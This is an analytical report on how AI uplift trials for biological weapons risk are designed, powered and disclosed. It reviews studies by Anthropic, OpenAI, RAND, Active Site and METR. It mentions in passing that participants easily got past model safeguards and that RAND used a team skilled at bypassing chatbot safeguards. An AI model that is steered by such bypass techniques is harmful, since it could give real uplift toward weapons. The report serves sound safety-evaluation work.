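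As with benchmarks, the developer has to state the model version, safeguards and tools, but commercial models can change during a long trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A developer testing its own model can avoid this problem by keeping one version running until the trial ends.

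### The stand-in task and its marking

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless substitute or ask for a written plan. McCaslin and colleagues describe several compromises. A harmless microbe may be easier or harder to work with than a dangerous one. Researchers can study the whole process loosely or one step closely, but rarely both. If they provide equipment for only one method, participants who would have succeeded with another will fail. Many of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed strongly doubted that written plans resemble a realistic threat.

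A null result on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the others, as a practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues. The developer should therefore explain why it chose the task and state which other routes it did not test. It should also run a small pilot, which can show that the task is too easy or too hard before the developer pays for a full trial.

Markers should not know which participants had the model. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order of the answers and measuring how well the markers agree. Markers may still guess who had the model from the writing. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with AI help were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Markers could score such answers too harshly if they dislike padded prose, or too generously if confident writing impresses them. A developer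 could ask its markers to guess which group each answer came from and publish how often they were right.

Kelly and colleagues also want new claims that AI has an effect to meet a stricter standard, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.) This protects the public from false claims that AI helps people. In weapons testing, however, missing uplift is the more dangerous mistake, and the stricter standard makes it easier to report "no statistically significant uplift". For claims that an effect is small or absent, they suggest equivalence testing, in which researchers have to show that the effect is smaller than a stated size.

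The three papers differ most on what to publish. Kelly and colleagues would put anonymised data on each participant, the instructions, the marking scheme and the prompts in a public archive. That would be hard to defend for a bioweapons trial, where the marking scheme is sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to disclose as much as they safely can, and Paskov and colleagues favour giving different audiences different levels of detail. Under any of these approaches, a developer could publish the hours, pay, recruitment, group sizes and rules for the control group.

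### What 57 novices gained

Zhang and colleagues disclosed most of these details, including the educational background of each of the ten non-science participants. The study used eight sets of biology tasks, all done on computers or on paper. The group with AI could use several models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The models kept their ordinary safeguards, but about 90% of the participants who used them gave no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards.

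People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times those of the control group, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe the result as 4.16 times "more accurate", which confuses odds with accuracy. The table gives average scores for four of the tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

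| Test | Tasks | People per task | Time limit | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 1 | 15 | 5 hours | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 15 | 13 hours | 0.582 | 0.534 |

The novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, the experts scored 0.310. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The researchers published both limits, so readers can give the comparison less weight.

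On many tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. A human trial can therefore underestimate the help available to someone who trusts the model's answer. Developers should publish the model's own score on the same task, so readers can see how much lower participants scored because they used it badly.

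The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the main method, so the control group started with the most useful thing a model could have found for them. They also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the final section. A developer that ran only this task and left out these details could truthfully have reported that novices got no uplift from several leading models in a 13-hour virology exercise.

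### People and tasks

With 1,500 participants in that exercise instead of 15, the researchers would only have measured the effect of a flawed task more precisely. A trial needs several tasks because any one of them may be unusually easy, badly written or unsuited to the model.

Giving each person more tasks also reduces the role of luck. Suppose people solve 10% of problems without a model and 30% with one. If five people in each group try one problem each, there is a 59% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and a 17% chance that nobody with the model does, so the trial can easily miss a threefold gain. If each person tries 20 problems, the expected totals are 10 successes without the model and 30 with it, and the gap is much harder to miss.

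Researchers learn less from 100 answers by five people than from 100 answers by 100 people, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Someone who searches well will do so on every problem. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the ten non-science participants produced about 390 answers, or 39 each. A reader who saw only the 390 would greatly overestimate the range of people the trial covered.

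The researchers reduced this problem by having each of the ten alternate between working with and without AI, so that differences in ability largely cancelled out. However, a person who alternates may learn something from a model on one task and use it on the next without the model, which would raise the control score and hide some uplift. Most of the 47 people with a science or technology background did only one task, always in the same group, which avoids this leakage but gives far less information about each person. A developer should therefore report the number of people, tasks and answers from each person, and whether anyone worked in both groups.

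### Anthropic's own trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. This was the planning trial of Claude Opus 4 described earlier. Anthropic recruited eight to ten people for each group through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

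The online primer *Claude 4* gives scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of about 2.5 times, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable. Readers need to know what the 13 points mean. If they are 95% margins of error, the true averages could plausibly be 12% to 38% for the control group and 50% to 76% for the Opus 4 group. The extremes of those ranges give an uplift of 1.3 to 6.3 times, which includes both 2.8 and the fivefold gain that Anthropic considered a significant additional risk.

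Later trials set a harder task for better-qualified people. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes giving PhD-level biologists 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus procedure. The marking scheme had 96 points and 18 "critical failures", any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
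|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not given in the text |
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, with its own control group of 11) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic wrote that people with Mythos Preview produced significantly better protocols than the control group, so this trial found uplift. But Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the group with the model, regardless of how the control group performed. A model could halve the number of failures and still miss that benchmark, and a reader told only that result might conclude that the model had not helped.

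The most useful missing number is the control group's average number of failures. An outside summary, *Section 2*, gives average marks of 0.27 for the control group, biologists with the internet, and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working alone, based on Anthropic's chart. If these readings are right, the model earned about two and a half times as many marks as the control group, which Anthropic could have stated in the text.

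Comparisons between the Claude models are less certain. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5. Both groups had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three, which Anthropic acknowledges may have affected the results. Chance could also explain a gap of one failure between two groups of ten. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group used a version without safeguards but does not say this about the Opus 4.6 group. If that group's version had safeguards, refusals may account for some of its failures.

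Anthropic's account also leaves out how it recruited the biologists, how much they had used AI, what it paid them and whether they were randomly assigned to groups. It also omits whether the control group's search engine showed AI-generated answers and whether the markers knew who had used a model.

The second trial in the system card tested the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, and several outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have counted a single plan as notable capability if the experts judged it both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met these criteria.

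Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group. The markers had to judge how much the model had helped without seeing what similar biologists would have written alone. If those biologists would have written nothing usable, a flawed but mostly coherent plan would be a large gain. A control group of ten would have taken 160 hours of work, costing $24,000 at $150 an hour, before marking.

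## What a null result can rule out

Ten more biologists would have given Anthropic only a rough comparison. In groups that small, a model has to help people a great deal before its effect stands out from the ordinary differences between them. If it doesn't, testers report "no statistically significant difference", which means only that chance could easily have produced a gap as large as the one they saw. Many readers mistakenly take it to mean that the model makes no difference.

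### Power and confidence intervals

Suppose a model doubles novices' success rate at some task from 10% to 20%, and a developer gives the task to 20 people with the model and 20 without. A typical result would be four successes with the model and two without, which is far from statistically significant. With two successes in the control group, eight people with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on a standard test.

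If the doubling were real, a trial of this size would detect it only about 11% of the time. This probability is the trial's statistical power. A developer could run the trial and truthfully report no significant uplift, but it would very probably report the same thing whether or not the model was dangerous.

A confidence interval is more useful to a reader than the words "not significant" because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of trials. Two trials might both find that people with and without a model succeed equally often, so that the ratio of their success rates is 1, and a report that says only "not significant" would make them look the same. If the interval around that ratio runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the model probably raises the success rate by no more than 10%. If it runs from 0.2 to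 5, the model might be multiplying the success rate by five.

Whether an interval is reassuring also depends on the smallest effect that would matter, which no trial can measure. The developer has to choose that threshold by considering who might misuse the model and how often they would try. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to state which effects an uplift experiment does and doesn't have enough power to detect.

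### Two null results from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early RAND experiment in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

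Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, against 3.52 for those written without one, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.64). The chatbots may even have made the plans worse. Kelly and colleagues avoid "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Mouton and colleagues deserve credit for stating that their study could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but this is the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. Dividing the observed difference of 0.22 by its published t-value of 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45, and with 12 teams a difference has to reach about 2.23 standard errors, or about 1.0 point, to be significant. If a chatbot truly improved plans by 1.0 point, the study would therefore have found a significant effect only about half the time. For an 80% chance,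 the true improvement would have had to be about 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the chatbot's effect runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

The teams also differed too much for the study to be precise. RAND added a team skilled at bypassing chatbots' safeguards, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest in the study. The researchers credited this to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the chatbot. Only four experts scored that plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. That drop was more than twice the difference between the groups with and without a chatbot. One of the two chatbots refused so many questions that its teams went back to Google, so part of the null result came from its safeguards.

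RAND's researchers wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but they concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted a broader statement from the report and its press release, that such models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and thought it might overstate a result that concerned only written plans.

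OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used the internet alone, and the other half could also use GPT-4, with the biologists given a special version that did not refuse. Everyone completed five written tasks, scored out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' scores by 0.25 and 0.41.

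None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction. With many comparisons, one is likely to look significant by chance, so the correction divides the usual 0.05 cut-off by the number of comparisons. Five measures of five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons, so a full correction would have lowered the cut-off to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

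The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the obvious thing to test was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, so OpenAI needed only one main test and no correction for multiple comparisons. He also pointed out that each group had only 25 people and that an experiment like this can never prove that an effect is zero.

Marcus's main objection is right, though some of his other arguments are weaker. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus called this a fourfold improvement, but a split at least that lopsided in GPT-4's favour would occur by chance about 17% of the time. He also noted that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if the tasks were independent. But the same 50 people did all five, so a few unusually good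 biologists in one group could have raised its scores on every task.

OpenAI largely accepted the broader point about false reassurance. It said it kept the study small because every participant learned something about making biological threats, and a larger trial would have spread that knowledge to more people.

Researchers using later models found much clearer gains on written and computer-based work, including in Anthropic's planning trial and in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Evidence from real laboratories was much thinner, because the few published studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of these, a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. It gives no fixed rule for the number of participants in a descriptive study but notes that more people would reveal more.

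### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. Active Site then gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

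Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials to request. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

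An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so that others could check the procedure. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before testing. The analysts did not know who had used AI until they had fixed their methods.

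Active Site registered the trial before it began and the detailed analysis plan later, before the analysts learned who was in which group. Hong and colleagues list the changes they made. On the second day, they relaxed the entry requirement for the later tasks because few people were passing the first one. They also lowered the amount of DNA that participants had to produce, before anyone had submitted any. After the trial ended, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little starting material to reach it. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.

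The change to the pass mark is the most sensitive because it affected the main measure after all the work was finished. The analysts did not yet know the group assignments, so they could not choose a mark that favoured either group. The original mark could only have made success rarer in both groups.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the three central tasks. The table gives the results for everyone who entered the trial, with the rates for the separate tasks calculated from the published ratios and differences.

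| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks together | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

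### What the trial supports

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the trial's most demanding measure, though the results suggested a positive trend. The abstract makes a slightly stronger claim, that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. But the paper's interval allows for AI having cut completion to a quarter or multiplied it by as much as 2.62, which most people would call a substantial increase.

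The interval is so wide because so few people completed the central tasks. From simulations based on a pilot, the researchers had expected 18.8% of people with the internet and 40.4% of people with AI to complete them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Outside forecasters also overestimated completion, at 12% and 27% respectively. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

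The planners expected AI to raise the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points. The trial's interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher, which rules out a gain that large. But they also expected a 2.15-fold relative gain, and the trial does not rule that out. How reassuring these results are depends on how many people might try, as it does with any threshold that a developer states as a multiple.

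The cell result is stronger evidence that AI helped. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. More of them succeeded, though that difference was just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). The result for all 153 participants is still safer to rely on, though the attendance cutoff excluded similar numbers from each group, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the AI group.

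Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The estimate for completing all three central tasks is slightly lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced so few successes, and they say so. It is therefore reasonable to guess that AI gave modest help, but it is uncertain whether it helped at all.

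They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task must have passed the first four, so these results are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. The pattern still suggests that AI helped people get started, even if few of them finished.

A reader who saw only "no significant difference" should have changed their mind very little. Suppose that before the trial they thought AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or to make no difference. A trial with 36% power misses a real doubling 64% of the time, and it finds no significant difference about 95% of the time when AI has no effect. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. With 90% power, it would have lowered it to about 10%. The full results support a somewhat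 stronger conclusion, which is a good reason to publish them.

The trial may have missed some of the help that AI can give. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, participants struggled to get accurate advice about assembling DNA, and the models dated from mid-2025. But the tasks were also easier to finish than a whole project would be, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and materials and presented the stages separately. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people behind the trial, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

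o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a benchmark of troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet both groups of novices in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model (METR, 2026). *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that AI is weakening the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It points out that neither study covered a novice who designs an experiment with AI and pays a commercial laboratory to carry it out. The evidence on laboratory work was still mixed in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and the size of any gain may depend on what users already know.

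### How many people a better trial would need

The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on how often the control group succeeds. In Active Site's internet group, 6.6% completed the central tasks. If AI doubled that to 13.2%, a standard approximation gives the number of people in each group that a trial would need to detect the doubling with 90% power:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 346

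The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks only for improvement, and the 1.282 gives the test 90% power. The second bracket measures how much the two success rates vary by chance, and the last term is the difference between them. The study would therefore have needed roughly 350 people per group, more than four times as many as it had.

This calculation gives the size of a trial that would probably detect a doubling of the success rate. A developer that wants to claim that its model does *not* double the success rate needs a different kind of test. In a non-inferiority trial, drug researchers usually try to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. A weapons uplift trial would similarly have to show that the ratio of success rates with and without the model is below a stated limit, such as 2. An equivalence trial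 also sets a lower limit, to show that the effect is small in both directions. For safety, only the upper limit matters, because a model that lowers the success rate is not a safety concern.

The developer succeeds only if the whole plausible range lies below the limit. If AI truly makes no difference and the success rate is 6.6% in both groups, the number of people per group for a 90% chance of showing this is:

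(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × (0.934 ÷ 0.066) ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 504

The table repeats both calculations for other success rates, with rounded numbers of people per group.

| Success rate without AI | To detect a doubling | To show that the effect is less than a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 85 |
| 18.8% (Active Site's plan) | 95 | 155 |
| 6.6% (Active Site's result) | 350 | 500 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 3,500 |

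Showing that AI raises a 6.6% success rate by less than half would take nearly 1,500 people per group. Even 500 per group would mean about 156,000 laboratory hours if everyone attended every session, compared with about 24,000 for Active Site's trial. But if 55% of the control group succeeded, as happened with growing cells, about 85 people per group would be enough to rule out an increase of half. A developer could therefore learn more from testing a moderately difficult stage than from testing a whole procedure that almost nobody finishes, provided that stage holds weapon-makers back.

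This kind of test also removes the advantage of running a weak trial, because a very small trial will produce a wide interval and fail. Active Site's main result would fail the test if the limit were 2.

Setting the limit means judging how much added danger is acceptable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Someone who accepts that estimate and would tolerate anything short of a doubled risk could set the limit at 5, and Active Site's result would pass. The estimate is only a forecast, and many people would find a much smaller increase in pandemic risk unacceptable. A developer should set the limit before the trial and explain how much harm to expect from an uplift of that size.

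### Would the trial have noticed?

A large trial can still miss an effect if the researchers run it badly. If control participants secretly use chatbots, or the task is so hard that nobody can finish it, the two groups will look alike.

Drug regulators ask whether a trial has assay sensitivity, meaning the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. In depression trials, well-established antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo. If a new drug also does no better than a placebo, it may be useless, or the trial may have been unable to detect the effect of any antidepressant. To find out, researchers can add a third group that receives an established drug. If that group improves more than the placebo group and the group on the new drug does not, the null result is evidence that the new drug doesn't work.

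An uplift trial could include a third group with help that ought to work, such as an experienced technician who answers questions. Suppose that 40% of this group completed Active Site's central tasks, while both other groups stayed near 6%. Readers could then be fairly confident that the models had helped far less than a good teacher would. But if the technician's group also stayed near 6%, the tasks would have been too hard for novices in eight weeks, and readers could learn almost nothing about AI from the null result. The extra group could be small, because about 25 people per group would be enough to detect a jump from 6.6% to 40%, while detecting a doubling would take hundreds of people.

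Active Site had no such group. Its cell result is partial evidence of assay sensitivity, since the trial detected faster progress on a task where many people succeeded. That gives some reason to trust the null results on the other tasks, but less than a direct check would, because so few people completed them.

Developers could check expert graders in the same way. They could mix a plan by a leading specialist and one by a generalist, both written without AI, in among the plans being graded and see whether the graders scored them differently. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.1, graders could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists' when both had used the model. The model may have closed the gap between them, or the graders may not have been able to see such a gap. Plans written without the model would help to separate these explanations.

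### When three experts see no danger

Small expert panels have the same sample-size problem. Suppose a developer shows a model to three experts and none sees a danger. If a share *p* of all qualified experts would see one, the chance that none of the three does is (1 − *p*)³. This chance is at least 5% for any *p* up to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. The panel's result is therefore compatible with a clear majority of qualified experts seeing a danger.

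| Experts, none of whom sees a danger | Largest share who might, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

This applies to the three chemists who judged Mythos 5.1, none of whom rated it equal to a world-leading expert. It also applies to the ten biologists who used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic scenario. None of the plans met Anthropic's criteria, but the result is consistent with a success rate as high as 26% for people like them. At that rate, an attacker with several such people would have a good chance of at least one success.

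The calculation assumes that the experts are a random sample and judge independently. A developer learns less than the table suggests if it finds its experts through one contractor or lets them confer before scoring. RAND's experts scored each plan separately, then discussed it before giving final scores. A developer using this method can publish both sets of scores to show how much the discussion changed them.

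For novel weapons, a developer may never find 59 suitable specialists, since Anthropic's threshold refers to perhaps a few hundred in the world. The developer can still report the upper limit beside its finding in one line of a system card, such as "None of our three chemists saw a danger, but up to 63% of chemists like them might see one."

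## Withheld details and independent verification

A developer can publish the upper limit for a panel of three chemists without helping anyone make a weapon, but it can't be as open about the plans its experts graded or the marking scheme for a test on growing a dangerous virus. Because part of the evidence for a negative finding will always stay private, readers who want to check the finding usually have to rely on an outsider who has seen that evidence.

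### Reasons for withholding

The most serious reason for withholding details is an information hazard, the risk that publishing true information helps someone do harm. An answer that earned full marks on a weapons test could work as instructions, and the marking scheme is almost as sensitive. Developers also worry about attention hazards, where publicity gives people the idea of misusing a model in a way they had not considered.

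Secrecy laws prevent developers from publishing some details, mostly about nuclear weapons. Another reason to withhold details is that test questions can leak into training data, even at companies that try to prevent it. According to The Next Web, the Anthropic model that reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report pointed out that a mechanism for keeping material out of training had failed repeatedly and that some tests had leaked. Developers also withhold trade secrets, such as their scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. Anthropic's scaling policy lists personal privacy and contracts with other organisations as further reasons.

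Each reason covers only some of the details in a report.

| Detail | Main reason to withhold it | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants, hours, pay, token budget, number of runs | Rarely any | The figures |
| Scores, margins of error, smallest detectable effect | Rarely any | The figures |
| Participants' backgrounds | Privacy, if the group is small | Descriptions of the group as a whole |
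| Test questions | Leaks into training data, sometimes an information hazard | The number and type, and one example with sensitive parts blacked out |
| Marking scheme | Information hazard | The range of the scale, the pass mark and how far the markers agreed |
| Successful answers and plans | Information hazard | How many there were and how the markers rated them |
| Fine-tuning data and methods | Information hazard and trade secrets | Hours and computing spent, and the gain in score |
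| Nuclear weapons tasks | Classification | The date of the test and the version of the model |

A reader can recognise most weak tests from the figures in the first two rows, and nobody can build a weapon from them.

### Who gets to see what

The main industry proposal for handling sensitive details is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which sorts information by audience.

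| Audience | Information they may receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, one example question with hazardous parts removed, participants' expertise, the models tested, the main results, and the study's limits, including its statistical power |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the scaffolds and fine-tuning used |
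| The developer, the evaluator and sometimes government agencies | Ways to exploit a particular model, the data used to improve its biology scores, and private question sets |

Under the tiers the Forum published on March 18, 2025, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. Even by this rule, most of what current reports leave out should be public. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, but the model reports they released that spring lacked an adequate example question.

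Members and advisers of the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing. Many experts wanted them to, but there was not enough agreement to recommend it. The Forum suggests that a developer could instead publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or general techniques such as giving the model tools. Publishing the hours would supply the total staff time, which STREAM does not require.

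The Forum's advice to keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private seems too strict. Active Site published the design of its laboratory trial, its statistical methods and its changes of plan, and nobody learned to make a weapon from them because the tasks were harmless. Following the Forum's advice would have hidden the details that let readers see how little the trial could rule out. It makes more sense to restrict methods only when the task itself is dangerous.

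Under the Forum's proposal, the right audience can also depend on the result. If a test shows that a particular model has an exploitable weakness, the developer should keep the details private until it has fixed the problem, or for a set time such as 12 months. This is sensible for a single weakness, but it could distort the overall record. If a developer publishes full details of reassuring tests but only a risk level for worrying ones, readers will see detailed evidence only for the reassuring results. The developer could avoid this by stating in its registered plan, before it knows the results, what it will publish, and by listing every test even when it withholds the findings.

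Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more than usual when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders have more need to check the reasoning and, if the claim is correct, the test materials contain little dangerous output from the model. This argument works well for a model that fails at everything, but less well for today's negative findings, most of which are that a model falls short of a higher threshold. Expert exercises with Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, may have produced a lot of hazardous material even though Anthropic placed the model below CB-2. The argument still supports full disclosure of how those exercises were designed, but the transcripts would have to go to a smaller audience.

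### How an attestation works

Sharing the evidence with a trusted network helps the public only if someone in that network reports back. STREAM gives credit for attestation, a signed statement in which an outside body confirms that it has seen the withheld evidence and says what that evidence supports.

The developer first has to mark what it has removed. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of its risk reports and to try to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that the reasons will often be very general. The developer then gives an outside verifier the complete file. For a biology benchmark, this could include all the questions, the marking scheme, the model's answers, the logs of each run and any internal disagreement about the result. The verifier signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the material, questions the testers and writes a statement,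 which the developer checks for secrets before publication.

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 9 of 33 private questions correctly, well below a rule-out score of 15. A verifier could write a useful statement that would not help an attacker: "We read all 33 questions, and 21 of them require planning. We chose 60 of the model's answers at random, marked them again and agreed with the developer on 57. The token budget in the report matches the logs. We did not run the model ourselves. We had three weeks and received no payment." A reader would learn almost nothing if the verifier wrote only, "We reviewed the evaluation and found the approach reasonable."

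The verifier needs to choose which answers to re-mark. Suppose a developer marked 200 answers and wrongly counted 10 successes as failures. If the verifier re-marks 30 answers chosen at random, it has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes, and with 60 answers the chance rises to about 97%. If the developer picks the sample, the verifier may find none of them, even if the developer picks answers it considers typical.

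A verifier can also judge whether the developer should have withheld a detail at all. Without this check, a developer can call almost anything sensitive. Anthropic (2025) allowed such a check in a pilot report on the risk of misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 4. It blacked out text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but showed that text to METR. In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic withheld a whole incident that the reviewing model rated among the most informative. The Next Web reported that, in the model's assessment, Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

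### METR's review of an Anthropic report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of how to disclose what a verifier saw. It concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, rather than weapons. But Anthropic made the same kind of claim as a finding of no uplift, that the model lacked an ability and the risk was therefore very low.

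METR listed the unpublished material Anthropic had given it: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had seen five passages missing from a public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR started work on March 6, sent Anthropic its disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered its finished reviews on April 27.

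The survey was Anthropic's main evidence. The company had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them thought so. Five had at first given a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR found the miscounted response when Anthropic told it in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also saw that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so 15 employees could all have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%.

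The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title and opening stated that it would help rule a threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities the company did not expect to see. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries. An expert panel on weapons could have the same problems, and readers of the published report would have trouble detecting them.

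METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model and partly on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Separating the two judgements is useful to readers, because publishing only METR's agreement would have hidden the weakness of Anthropic's case.

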